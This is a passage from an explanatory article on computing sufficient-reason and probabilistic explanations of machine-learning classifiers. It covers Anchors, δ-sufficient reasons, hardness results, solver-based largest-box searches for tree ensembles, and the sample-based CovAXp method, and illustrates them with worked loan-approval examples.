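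Explanations become much shorter if we fit a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every record and explain the tree instead. The antelope's explanation is then "gives milk", and the crow's is "gives no milk and has feathers". These explanations can't conflict, but they are guarantees about the tree, and the original classifier may behave differently on animals outside the dataset.

Other researchers accept the risk of conflict and concentrate on brevity. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents a fast method that averaged 2.48 features per explanation, close to the optimum of 2.36. Its guarantee still covers only the sample, so an honest explanation to an applicant would begin "Everyone in our records with a stable job...", a much weaker claim than "Everyone with a stable job...".

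### What if the constraint is broken?

A guarantee that relies on a constraint can fail when an applicant violates it. Suppose B loses the job but the credit record stays good for a few months. B is now (0,1,0,0), and the bank refuses, although {credit} was supposed to guarantee approval. The bank refuses three of the four applicants whom the constraint ruled out. The guarantee from {job, credit} remains correct for all 16 inputs.

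Gorji and Rubin assume that no input ever violates a constraint. This assumption is safe for "an income above $30,000 is also above $20,000", which can fail only if the data are corrupt. It is less safe for university prerequisites, because a department can waive them. "Good credit implies a stable job" is only a pattern in the population, and a recession could break it. For patterns like this, it may be better to treat the excluded inputs as improbable and work with probabilities.

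In the loan example, {job, credit} covers exactly the same allowed applicants as {credit}. Extending the guarantee to impossible inputs therefore adds one feature to the explanation without making it less general, contrary to the usual objection to such guarantees.

Ignoring constraints on the features can make an explanation longer and less general. Gorji and Rubin describe a company that shortlists graduates according to which of four courses they took: logic, probability, artificial intelligence and knowledge representation. The university's rules allow nine combinations of courses, and five of them lead to an interview. Given those rules, "took knowledge representation" is sufficient for an interview and covers four of the five. Without the rules, the explanation must add either logic or probability, and each version covers only three.

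So a tool should add back the values that the constraint implies, such as B's stable job, whenever this makes the condition sufficient for all inputs. When it doesn't, the explanation should state the constraint, as in "You took knowledge representation, and under the current course rules that guarantees an interview."

Checking inputs that aren't supposed to occur can also help engineers find faults. One of the ordinary reasons for the tic-tac-toe tree's output is that O is absent from four particular squares. An empty board meets that condition, so the tree would classify it as having three X's in a row. A constraint that allowed only finished games would hide this fault, which would matter if someone used the tree during a game.

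## When is a larger subset with exceptions better?

A few unusual inputs can force an exact explanation to be long and narrow. If the reader can accept some exceptions, the condition can drop features or widen ranges to cover more inputs. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the classifier classifies the added inputs.

### Precision and the relaxed problem

The *precision* of a condition φ is the probability that the classifier labels an input positive, given that the input satisfies φ:

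precision(φ) = Pr(f(z) = 1 | z ∈ S(φ)).

The relaxed definition of an explanation still requires the instance to satisfy φ, but replaces S(φ) ⊆ P with precision(φ) ≥ δ. Up to a fraction 1 − δ of the subset, measured by probability, may then lie outside the positive set. A set of the instance's feature values that reaches this threshold is called a *δ-sufficient reason*, and the goal is usually to find one with the largest coverage or the fewest features. With δ = 1, every input in the subset must be positive, except for inputs with zero probability.

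Recall that 80% of loan applicants have a stable job, 50% good credit, 30% a high income and 50% no debt, all independently. {job, credit} is exact, so its precision is 1, and its coverage is 0.40. Dropping the job raises the coverage to 0.50. The bank refuses someone with good credit only if they have no job (probability 0.2) and also lack the combination of high income and no debt (probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85). The precision of {credit} is therefore

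1 − 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.83.

That is a poor exchange. The larger subset adds the 10% of all applicants who have good credit but no job, and the bank approves only 15% of them, compared with 49% of applicants overall. Belonging to the added group is therefore evidence of a refusal. The overall precision stays high only because the old subset makes up four fifths of the new one.

When one subset contains another, this check is easy to do for any classifier. If the smaller subset has coverage c₁ and precision p₁, and the larger has c₂ and p₂, the precision of the added part is

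(c₂p₂ − c₁p₁) / (c₂ − c₁).

The classifier on two numbers shows exceptions in a better light. It accepts x and y when x + y is at least 10, and its largest exact box is [5, 10] × [5, 10]. Suppose the inputs are uniform over the square. A box can then extend past the line x + y = 10 as long as the corner that sticks out is small enough. The largest box with precision δ has sides of length 10/(2 − √(2(1 − δ))), which gives these areas:

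| Precision required | Lower limit for x and y | Area of box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.62 | 28.9 |
| 0.95 | 4.06 | 35.3 |
| 0.90 | 3.56 | 41.5 |

Allowing exceptions in 1% of the box enlarges it by 16%, and allowing them in 5% enlarges it by 41%. At 5%, the classifier accepts about 83% of the added area, so the explanation is correct for most of it.

### How Anchors finds a rule

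Anchors, the 2018 tool by Ribeiro and colleagues, searches for a high-precision rule using only the model's outputs. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a *perturbation distribution*, which is a way of generating test inputs that satisfy a given rule. For tables, the tool fixes the values in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a real record. For images, it keeps some regions of the picture and pastes another image over the rest.
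2. The user sets a precision threshold, which was 0.95 in the paper. The tool accepts a rule only when it is 95% confident that the rule reaches the threshold.
3. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and forms candidates by adding one of the instance's feature values.
4. The tool estimates each candidate's precision by sampling. It uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm that puts a confidence interval around each estimate and spends new samples on the current leader and its most promising rival. Sampling stops when the rival can't be better by more than a small tolerance.
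5. The tool keeps the ten best candidates and extends each of them by one more value. Keeping several candidates is called beam search, and it makes one unlucky early choice less harmful.
6. Of all the rules that reach the threshold, the tool returns the one with the largest coverage. It can discard any candidate with less coverage than the best rule so far, because adding values never increases coverage.

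For applicant A, who has all four advantages, the best single value is credit, with a precision of 0.83, followed by income with 0.70. Neither reaches the threshold of 0.95. In the next round, {job, credit} and {income, no debt} both have a precision of 1, and the tool returns {job, credit} because it covers more applicants. With a threshold of 0.80, the search would have ended with {credit} after one round.

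Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on three datasets with three models each, all small by current standards. The rules' average precision on new records ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. LIME's ranged from 65.7% to 81.0% when a simulated user applied every explanation to every record. This test puts LIME at a disadvantage because its explanations are supposed to hold only near the instance. When the researchers tuned a cut-off so that LIME matched the precision of Anchors, neither tool had consistently higher coverage.

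The released software differs somewhat from this description. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that for text, the default implementation minimises rule length instead of maximising coverage. *A Sea of Words* (2022) found that the software sometimes included the word "indie" in explanations of a model that ignores that word. The paper proves that an exhaustive search would never include such a word, and suggests that the sampling-based optimisation may be the cause.

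### Do the rules survive an exact check?

A solver can check a rule against every possible input if the model can be translated into logical constraints. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees. On two of their five datasets, more than 99% of the rules from Anchors had counterexamples, and on two others more than 80% did.

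A model of animal classes labelled a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the data also fits that description, but the model labelled it an amphibian. The exact explanation needed six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

These percentages overstate how badly Anchors does. A rule with a precision of 0.95 is allowed to have exceptions, so a single counterexample among millions of combinations doesn't show that the rule falls short of that precision. Some counterexamples are also impossible inputs. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated this kind of check with constraints extracted from the data, and Anchors' rules were then typically correct more than 60% of the time.

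*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the exact test by pointing out that the Anchors paper describes a rule as making the other features "not matter". That is a fair criticism of the wording. The review also cites an experiment that counted exceptions instead of looking for just one, and reports that the probability of a wrong prediction was significant.

Direct measurements of precision are more relevant, and the results are mixed. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) ran Anchors on 50 images of handwritten 3s and 5s with a target precision of 0.95. The average precision was only 0.66 on these images, but 0.98 on income records. They measured precision with a distribution learned from the data, not with the perturbations that Anchors used, so the change of distribution may explain part of the shortfall on images.

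Better optimisation can help too. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) uses a solver to find the rule of a given length that makes the fewest errors on a sample. Its rules had lower precision errors than those from Anchors on every benchmark tested.

### How much shorter do explanations get?

The case for allowing exceptions is strong for images. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that altering a small region of an image can often flip a classifier's output. An exact explanation has to fix enough pixels to prevent every such alteration, so it covers much of the image even when the object is small.

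Their alternative is the *δ-relevant set*, which is a δ-sufficient reason assuming all yes/no inputs are equally likely. One of their examples is a classifier that accepts a string of eight binary digits if it contains three zeros in a row. For the string 01000010, any three adjacent zeros are an exact sufficient reason. If we fix only the third and fourth digits, both 0, a random completion still contains three zeros in a row 78% of the time, so these two digits are enough for δ = 0.75.

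Wang and colleagues use more realistic probabilities. They first fit a *probabilistic circuit*, which models how feature values occur together and allows fast exact calculations. They then look for a set of at most k feature values that maximises the *expected prediction*, the classifier's average score when the remaining features vary according to the circuit's distribution. If several sets tie, they choose the most probable one, which has the highest coverage.

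They maximise the expected prediction instead of precision because it is often much easier to compute. It also distinguishes a confident yes from a narrow one. It still says something about precision. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when its score is at least T, and the score can't exceed U once the chosen values are fixed. If p is the precision, a share p of the scores is at most U and the rest are below T, so the average score is less than pU + (1 − p)T whenever exceptions exist. Rearranging gives

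p > (expected prediction − T) / (U − T).

With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an expected prediction of 0.9, the precision must be above 0.8.

On the 50 digit images, which have 784 pixels each, the results were:

| Explanation | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues, as many pixels as Anchors used | 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues, 10 pixels | 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 pixels | 1.00 |
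| Wang and colleagues, 30 pixels | 1.00 |

Using 10 pixels instead of 20 lowers precision by about one percentage point and makes the typical explanation about 19 times more probable, assuming the paper reports natural logarithms. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted individual explanations. Near full certainty, a small loss of confidence made explanations much simpler.

This is good evidence that the last bit of certainty is expensive, but the images had no exact explanations to compare with. The value of 1.00 is a rounded estimate from 10,000 samples, and an exact guarantee might need far more than 30 pixels. The income data allow a direct comparison, because the researchers cut them to 11 features and found the smallest exact explanations by brute force. Those needed 4.3 features on average, while two features were enough for an average precision of 0.95. (That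 average includes some explanations well below 0.95.)

Speed is another practical consideration. Anchors took an average of 454 seconds on the digit images, compared with 347 for the new method with 30 pixels and 16 processor threads. *MAnchors* (2025) tries to speed up Anchors by reusing and adapting rules already found.

### Adding a true fact can lower precision

With exact guarantees, a sufficient condition stays sufficient when we add another of the instance's values, but when exceptions are allowed, the addition can make it invalid. Consider an applicant with a stable job, good credit, a low income and no debt, (1,1,0,1). {credit} has a precision of 0.83. If we add low income, the combination of high income and no debt can no longer lead to approval, so only people with a job get the loan and the precision falls to 0.80. At δ = 0.82, {credit} is therefore a valid explanation, but {credit,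 low income} is not.

Because of this failure of *monotonicity*, the simplest way to shorten an explanation can miss a shorter valid one. That method goes through the instance's values once and deletes each one that isn't needed. Suppose δ = 0.82 and the tool tries deleting the job first. The other three values have a precision of 0.80, which is below δ, so the job stays. Credit also stays, because without it the precision would be 0.50. The tool then deletes the low income and the absence of debt and returns {job, credit}, although {credit} alone is also valid.

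Here a second pass would fix the mistake, since the job can be deleted once the low income is gone. More passes don't always help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three yes/no features, all true for the instance. The probabilities in the example fit only one classifier, which outputs 1 unless exactly two features are true. If every input is equally likely and δ = 5/8, the full list of values is valid, with a precision of 1. Deleting any one value lowers the precision to 1/2, so a tool that deletes values one at a time stops immediately. But deleting all three gives a precision of exactly 5/8, which meets the threshold.

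The empty condition is a poor explanation because it applies to every input, so the reader learns only that most outputs are positive. The threshold should therefore be well above the overall share of positive inputs, which is 0.49 for the loan classifier.

### Which relaxed problems can a computer solve?

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem, deciding whether a δ-relevant set with at most k features exists, is NPᴾᴾ-complete for classifiers in general and any fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. This makes it extremely hard, because an algorithm has to search through the possible sets, and even checking one of them is a hard counting problem.

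Sampling can replace most of the counting. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses a standard bound on the error of an estimate from random samples. By that bound, about 26,500 samples are enough to estimate a precision to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many features there are. But sampling can't establish that a condition has no exceptions, because the samples may miss a rare one.

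The search remains hard because, with d features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α above 0, unless P = NP. Returning every feature already guarantees a factor of d, which is hardly worse. Wäldchen and colleagues prove this even for a version that ignores borderline cases, where the precision is just below δ. These are worst-case results, so the search may still be manageable for a particular model.

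Even decision trees are hard to explain when exceptions are allowed, although a program can easily count the exceptions by adding up the leaves. Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest δ-sufficient reason unless P = NP, whatever the value of δ. The same is true of finding a δ-sufficient reason that contains no smaller one, when δ is part of the input. This second task is easy for trees when δ = 1, so allowing exceptions makes it harder.

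The task is easy again for *monotone* trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no. The loan rule has this property, so repeated deletion works for it. Arenas and colleagues also handle practical cases with a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a logical formula.

Linear models are the best case so far for allowing exceptions. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe one with 1,000 yes/no features, where the first has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each. The output is positive when the weights of the true features add up to at least 1,250. If every feature is true, an exact explanation needs the first feature and 250 others. In a random input, about half of the other 999 features will be true, far more than the 250 required, so the first feature alone has a precision above 0.999999. Allowing fewer than one exception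 in a million cuts the explanation from 251 features to one.

Their algorithm relies on ranking the features by how much they support the output. For linear models, when all inputs are equally likely, adding features in this order never lowers the precision. For example, suppose the weights are (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), the threshold is 5 and the instance is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The first feature alone gives a precision of 1/2, adding the third raises it to 7/8, and adding the fourth raises it to 1. The algorithm therefore only has to search along this list, estimating a few precisions by sampling, to find where the precision crosses δ.

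The algorithm picks a random target within a small distance ε of δ and returns the smallest explanation for that target. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a bank customer won't care whether an explanation holds for 95% of applicants or 94.9997%. That seems right, though a bank that has promised 95% should aim slightly higher. The size of the explanation can still change a lot within that range, as with the 251 features. The algorithm is also slow in practice, and the paper already describes it as computationally demanding with 500 features and ε = 0.1.

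A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations puts these problems into one framework. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, treat each kind of explanation as a search for a small feature set S whose value v(S) is at least δ. In the local version, v(S) is the precision of the instance's own values, and adding a feature can lower it. In the global version, v(S) is an average over all instances:

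v(S) = E_x [ Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ].

This average never falls when S gains a feature. If a share p of the inputs that agree on S is positive, two of those inputs chosen at random get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Among loan applicants with good credit, for example, p is 0.83 and this probability is about 0.718. Splitting the group by income gives p = 0.90 for the 30% with high incomes and p = 0.80 for the 70% with low incomes. The weighted average of their probabilities is 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.68 = 0.722. Knowing the income therefore makes the output less certain for applicants with low incomes, but more certain on average.

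Since the global value never falls as features are added, deleting features one at a time always ends with a valid set that contains no smaller valid set. Bassan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. They prove the same for any model whose outputs can be computed in polynomial time, provided a fixed dataset stands in for the distribution. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the local version is intractable even with a fixed dataset, unless P = NP.

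However, the global version lists features, such as "credit and income", without their values, so it can't explain to an applicant why the bank approved the loan.

### Precision depends on the population

The strongest objection to allowing exceptions is that precision changes with the distribution, even if the classifier stays the same. If a recession reduces the share of applicants with a stable job from 80% to 50%, the precision of {credit} falls from 0.83 to 0.575. {job, credit} now covers fewer people, but still guarantees approval for everyone it covers. A wrong distribution can therefore make a relaxed condition misleading as an explanation, whereas it affects only the estimated coverage of an exact one.

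The tools also use different input distributions. {credit} has a precision of 0.83 for the original applicants, but 0.625 if all 16 inputs are equally likely, as Wäldchen and colleagues assume. Anchors generates its own inputs, and fixing some values while copying the rest from a real record can combine values that don't occur together. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines an anchor's precision over a stated distribution of inputs, which is better practice because others can then check the figure. Wang and colleagues learn the distribution from data, which is more realistic than treating all inputs as equally likely, but their guarantee depends on how well the learned distribution fits.

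Precision also doesn't show which inputs are the exceptions. Suppose a bank approves everyone with good credit except the members of one ethnic minority, who make up 4% of applicants with good credit. The subset {credit} then has a precision of 0.96, which passes a threshold of 0.95. The explanation leaves out ethnicity, although every exception is a case of discrimination.

Relaxed explanations can also contradict each other. At δ = 0.80, {credit} explains approvals with precision 0.83, and {no job} explains refusals with precision 0.85. Someone with good credit and no job satisfies both conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely when the threshold is high, and suggest warning the user and raising the threshold if one occurs. In this example, a threshold of 0.90 would exclude both conditions.

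### Where are exceptions acceptable?

Exceptions do little harm when the reader wants a general picture of a model and can investigate further. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a system answers questions about a photograph of a dog. The rule is that if a question contains the word "What", the system nearly always answers "dog". It gives this answer even to "What floor is featured in this picture?" An engineer who sees the rule has found a serious fault, even if a few "What" questions get other answers.

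Larger subsets with exceptions are also reasonable for images and other inputs with hundreds of features, where an exact explanation may be too long to read or impossible to compute. For the linear model with 1,000 features, almost anyone would prefer the explanation with one feature to the one with 251.

Exceptions are much harder to justify when people will treat the explanation as a promise. If a bank tells applicants that good credit gets them the loan, it misleads the 17% of applicants with good credit whom it refuses. An audit for discrimination shouldn't rely on relaxed explanations either, because they can leave out a group smaller than the tolerance. Exceptions are also a problem in security, because attackers choose their inputs and will look for the exceptions, however rare they are in normal use.

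If a short exact explanation exists, as it does for the loan classifier, the bank should give it. Otherwise it should state the precision and the population, and describe what the exceptions have in common. For {credit}, an honest explanation would be "83% of last year's applicants with good credit got the loan, and none of those we refused had a stable job."

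## How is the largest exact subset found?

Exact methods use a *solver*, a program that either finds an input meeting a list of requirements or proves that none exists. To test whether some of the instance's values are sufficient, they use the solver to search for a counterexample, an input that has those values but gets a negative output.

### Deleting features one at a time

The simplest method is the *deletion loop*. It starts with all the instance's values fixed, which is always sufficient, and frees the features one at a time in some order. After each feature is freed, the solver searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the loop fixes that feature again for good. Otherwise the feature stays free.

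For applicant A, who has all four advantages, the order job, credit, income, no debt gives these steps:

1. Free the job. Credit, income and no debt still guarantee approval, so the job stays free.
2. Free the credit. Income and no debt are still enough, so the credit stays free.
3. Free the income. Only "no debt" remains, and the solver returns (0,0,0,1), which the bank declines. The loop fixes the income again.
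4. Free the debt status. The solver returns (0,0,1,0), another refusal, so the loop fixes "no debt" again.

The result is {income, no debt}. Starting with income and debt instead gives {job, credit}. Only the first feature freed affects A's result, because freeing it rules out the reason that contains it and leaves only the other. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses which reason A is given.

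One pass is enough. If a counterexample forces the loop to keep a feature, it is still a counterexample after later deletions, when it has fewer values to match. (This argument fails when explanations may have exceptions, which is why repeated deletion worked badly there.)

The harder part is the solver's search for a counterexample. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022) use a MaxSAT solver to do this for boosted trees, where each tree adds a weight to the total of one class and the class with the largest total wins. A MaxSAT solver satisfies a set of required logical clauses and maximizes the total value of the optional clauses it satisfies. Here it finds the largest lead that a rival class could gain over the predicted class while the chosen values stay fixed. If that lead is negative, no counterexample exists.

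One of their examples uses six small trees to classify iris flowers. A flower with a petal length of 1.4 gets a total of 0.723 for the species setosa. With only the petal length fixed, versicolor can reach at most 0.641 and virginica stays at −0.416, so the petal length alone guarantees "setosa".

### Widening the remaining features

Inflation widens each value that the deletion loop kept into a set or range. In the 2023 paper by Izza and colleagues, the program widens a category, such as car colour, by adding one new value at a time and keeping it if the solver still finds no counterexample. For a number, the program first tries the highest possible value as the upper limit. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program instead raises the limit from the original value in small steps until a counterexample appears, then goes back one step. It finds the lower limit in the same way.

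The number of solver calls depends on the step size. In the grading example, the quiz mark was 5 and the program stopped at an upper limit of 6.6. Testing the top mark and then climbing in steps of 0.2 takes ten calls. A binary search, which halves the remaining interval each time, would take about six.

Tree models make this easier because a tree only compares a feature with fixed thresholds, called split points. Moving a value between two neighbouring split points doesn't change the model's output. Suppose a forest splits petal width only at 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65, and widths run from 0 to 3. For a flower with a width of 0.2, the only upper limits worth testing are 0.75, 1.55, 1.65 and 3. The program tests these and gets an exact answer, with no rounding from the step size.

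Izza and colleagues tested inflation on forests of 100 trees, each between 3 and 10 levels deep. Across 38 datasets, an inflated explanation took an average of 7.1 seconds to compute and a maximum of 144 seconds. Widening can take much longer than deletion. On one dataset with 41 features, a sufficient reason took 0.33 seconds to compute and an inflated one took 6.46 seconds.

The result still depends on the order. For example, the two-number classifier accepts when x + y is at least 10, so it accepts the instance (7, 7). If the program widens x first, y is still 7, so x can run from 3 to 10. Then y can rise to 10 but can't fall below 7, because x may now be as low as 3. This box has an area of 21, and so does the box from widening y first. Neither order finds the largest box, which has an area of 25.

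Alternately lowering the two limits by small equal steps would reach the best box here, but only because the instance is symmetrical. Starting from (8, 6), the same procedure ends at [6, 10] × [4, 10], which has an area of 24.

The loss can be much greater with more features. Suppose there are ten numbers, all equal to 7, and the classifier accepts when their sum is at least 50. The deletion loop frees two of them. Inflation then reduces the lower limit of a third number to 1 and leaves the other seven at 7. Reducing all ten lower limits to 5 instead gives a box with about five times the volume.

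### Searching for the largest box

Testing every box is impractical. A feature with 100 split points allows about 2,600 ranges around a value in the middle, so ten such features give about 10³⁴ boxes. The method Izza and colleagues published in 2025 finds the largest box for a tree ensemble, usually after testing only a few.

It needs a measure of size. One option is to multiply together the fraction of each feature's possible values that the box allows:

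size(E) = |E₁|/|D₁| × |E₂|/|D₂| × … × |Eₘ|/|Dₘ|,

where Eᵢ is the range allowed for feature i and Dᵢ is its full range. In one example, a model flags patients who are at least 60 years old and weigh at least 80 kg. If ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150, this box has a size of 20/60 × 70/100, or about 0.23. The solvers maximise sums, so the program adds the logarithms of the fractions, which gives the same ranking.

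Another option is to replace each fraction with the share of training records whose value lies in the range. The product then equals the share of records in the box only if the features are independent. If two features always rise and fall together and each range holds the upper half of the records, the box also holds half of them, but the product is a quarter.

The search relies on the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. A set of features that shares none with some contrastive explanation can't be sufficient, because changing only features outside the set can flip the output. For A, {job, no debt} shares no feature with {credit, income}, and the bank declines (1,0,0,1). If a set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, fixing its features prevents the output from flipping. Such sets are called *hitting sets*, and the sufficient reasons are the minimal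 hitting sets.

With ranges, a contrastive explanation also specifies which new values flip the output. For example, "age below 60" is a contrastive explanation for a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg. A box excludes a contrastive explanation if, for at least one feature in the explanation, the box's range contains none of the explanation's values. A box is exact when it excludes every contrastive explanation.

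There may be far too many contrastive explanations to list, so the method collects them only as it needs them:

1. One solver finds the largest box that contains the instance and obeys the rules collected so far. There are no rules at the start, so this is the whole input space.
2. Another solver looks for a counterexample inside the box.
3. If it finds one, the program reduces it to a contrastive explanation and adds a rule that every later box must exclude it. The search returns to step 1.
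4. If there is no counterexample, the program returns the box.

As an example of the loop, suppose a tree model approximates the two-number classifier with split points at 3, 5 and 7 on each feature. The model accepts an input only if the lower ends of the two intervals containing its values add up to at least 10. The instance is again (7, 7). Both values are in the top interval, so only the lower limits can vary.

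| Round | Lower limits (x, y) | Area | Counterexample | New rule for the lower limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 100 | (2, 7) | x at least 3 |
| 2 | 3, 0 | 70 | (7, 2) | y at least 3 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 49 | (4, 4) | x at least 5, or y at least 5 |
| 4 | 5, 3 | 35 | (5, 4) | x at least 7, or y at least 5 |
| 5 | 3, 5 | 35 | (4, 5) | x at least 5, or y at least 7 |
| 6 | 5, 5 | 25 | none | |

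The final box must be the largest exact box. Every exact box excludes all the counterexamples and so satisfies all the rules, and the solver has found the largest box that satisfies them. The loop must end because the split points allow only finitely many boxes and each round eliminates at least one, but in the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially.

Izza and colleagues suggest saving time by finding the single-feature contrastive explanations before the loop begins. In the example, these are "x below 3" and "y below 3". With both rules already in place, the search begins at round 3.

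Every box before the last one contains a counterexample, so stopping early does not produce an exact box. But the area of the latest box is an upper limit on the area of any exact box. In the example, the limit after round 4 is 35, and inflation guarantees an exact box of area 21 for comparison.

The loop's stopping test checks only for counterexamples, not whether the restricted features form a sufficient reason, as the definition requires. For the instance (10, 3) of the original two-number classifier, the test would accept the box [7, 10] × [3, 10], which the definition excludes. This looser test is an advantage for anyone who wants the largest subset.

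### Turning the search into a solver's language

Both halves of the loop must be encoded as variables and constraints that a solver can handle. The check for counterexamples encodes the trees. When each tree in a random forest casts one vote, a SAT solver can run this check using constraints that count votes. Boosted trees need the MaxSAT comparison of totals described above. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) adds an encoding for forests whose trees cast weighted votes, as in the software library scikit-learn.

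For the solver that finds the largest box, the paper compares three encodings:

- The naive MaxSAT encoding has a yes/no variable for every possible range of every feature. It allows only one range per feature, and each range earns a score equal to the logarithm of its size.
- The bounds-based MaxSAT encoding keeps these scores but adds variables for the limits, such as "the upper limit is at most 0.75".
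- The integer-programming encoding writes the bounds-based version as linear inequalities over variables that can be 0 or 1.

The bounds make it easier to add a rule. Suppose the solver finds that changing the flower's petal width from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the prediction to versicolor. The naive encoding has to separately forbid the ranges that end at 1.55, 1.65 and 3, while the bounds-based encoding needs only the rule that the upper limit is at most 0.75.

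### What does the exact search gain?

Izza and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets with only numerical features. For each dataset, they explained 25 predictions from a random forest, with a limit of 15 minutes per explanation, and compared the largest box with an ordinary inflated explanation. The table shows six of the datasets. "Share" is the average share of the input space's volume that the explanation covers, and the times for the largest box are for integer programming.

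| Dataset | Inflated: share | Largest: share | Inflated: time | Largest: time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bupa | 0.39% | 4.20% | 0.15 s | 13 s | 19 |
| appendicitis | 5.3% | 18.4% | 0.16 s | 97 s | 63 |
| ann-thyroid | 2.6% | 8.9% | 0.41 s | 2 s | 7 |
| wine-recog | 1.5% | 3.5% | 0.27 s | 196 s | 141 |
| iris | 9.7% | 9.9% | 0.20 s | 0.6 s | 8 |
| car | 52.4% | 53.6% | 0.21 s | 0.1 s | 2 |

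The exact search at least doubled the average share on six of the 12 datasets and increased it by 2% to 51% on the other six. The increase varied much more between single predictions. For one prediction in the ecoli dataset, the largest box was 6,350 times the size of the inflated one, which must have been tiny.

A larger box didn't usually restrict more features. On the wine data, it restricted an average of 4.3, compared with 11.2 for inflation. This is a better result than the doubled volume, because a reader can take in four ranges but probably not eleven.

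Whether the search finished depended on the encoding. Over all 300 predictions, the naive encoding ran out of time on 68, and the bounds-based MaxSAT encoding ran out on 34, including 20 of the 25 wine predictions. Integer programming finished all 300, taking about 33 seconds on average. That is over 100 times longer than inflation takes, but short enough for a bank explaining a single refusal or approval.

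Boosted trees gave similar results. The average share at least doubled on five of the 12 datasets, and on ann-thyroid it rose from 1.3% to 17.8%. The slowest dataset took 84 seconds on average.

The paper doesn't report how many trees the models had or how deep they were, so the times are a poor guide to larger models. The reported shares are volumes, and a box that doubles in volume may gain very few real people. The comparison also uses only one inflated explanation per prediction. Since inflation takes a fraction of a second, running it in 20 different orders and keeping the largest result might achieve much of the exact search's gain. It would be sensible to try this first and use the exact search only when finding the largest possible box is worth the wait.

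### Short explanations from a sample

All of these searches need the model's internal structure. CovAXp, which Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues presented in 2026, needs only a sample of records and the model's output for each one. It fixes values instead of finding ranges, and it looks for a short list of features rather than the largest subset.

The method takes each record whose output differs from the instance's and identifies the features that distinguish it from the instance. A list of features is sufficient on the sample if it includes at least one distinguishing feature for every such record. Finding such a list is the hitting-set problem again, with all the counterexamples known from the start.

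Three of the six loan records used earlier are refusals. Applicant A differs from (0,1,0,0) in job, income and debt, from (0,1,0,1) in job and income, and from (0,1,1,0) in job and debt. The job distinguishes A from all three, so CovAXp selects it first and returns "stable job".

When one feature isn't enough, the method adds others in order of their scores. The score counts the differently classified records that a feature rules out and adds a smaller bonus if records with the same output share the instance's value. Each new feature must rule out at least one record that the others missed, and it must not make an earlier feature redundant. If the search gets stuck, it backtracks to another branch.

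This order can miss the shortest list. In the paper's example, with five features and nine records, three features are enough but CovAXp returns four. Two features each rule out three records, and the bonus favours the one that isn't in the shortest list.

Such misses are uncommon. The researchers tested CovAXp on 350 predictions from random forests, ten from each of 35 datasets with up to 1,617 features, and used samples of up to 10,000 records. It returned a longer list than necessary in 36 cases. The averages below cover the 322 cases without a timeout or memory failure by any of the methods compared:

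| Method | Mean length | Mean time | Longest time | Same-output records covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 0.11 s | 1.07 s | 13% |
| Shortest possible list | 2.36 | 1.36 s | 216 s | 10% |
| Simple deletion on the sample | 3.44 | 0.15 s | 2.1 s | 5% |
| Anchors | 4.16 | 62 s | 600 s | 26% |

The optimal search is usually fast enough too, averaging 1.36 seconds. CovAXp's main advantage is avoiding that search's occasional waits of several minutes. CovAXp also covered slightly more records than the shortest lists. Anchors covered twice as many, but some of the records its rules covered had a different output.

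CovAXp can also allow exceptions. By default, an explanation must exclude every record with a different output, but the user can lower this requirement or limit the number of features. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues describe the setting as a trade-off between coverage and compactness. When they required explanations to exclude only 96% of those records, the average explanation was shorter than the exact optimum on 28 of 34 datasets.

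The 96% is the share of refusals that the explanation excludes, and it is easy to mistake for precision. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 refusals and 200 approvals. An explanation that excludes 96% of the refusals and covers 13% of the approvals applies to 40 refused applicants and 26 approved ones, so its precision is only 39%. A user who lowers the setting should check the precision separately.

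Even at the default setting, the guarantee covers only the sample. It also depends on how the program bins numerical values, because the tests treated two values in the same bin as equal. Adding records can only make the requirements stricter, since a record that proves a list insufficient still does so when the sample grows.

### Choosing a model that is easier to explain

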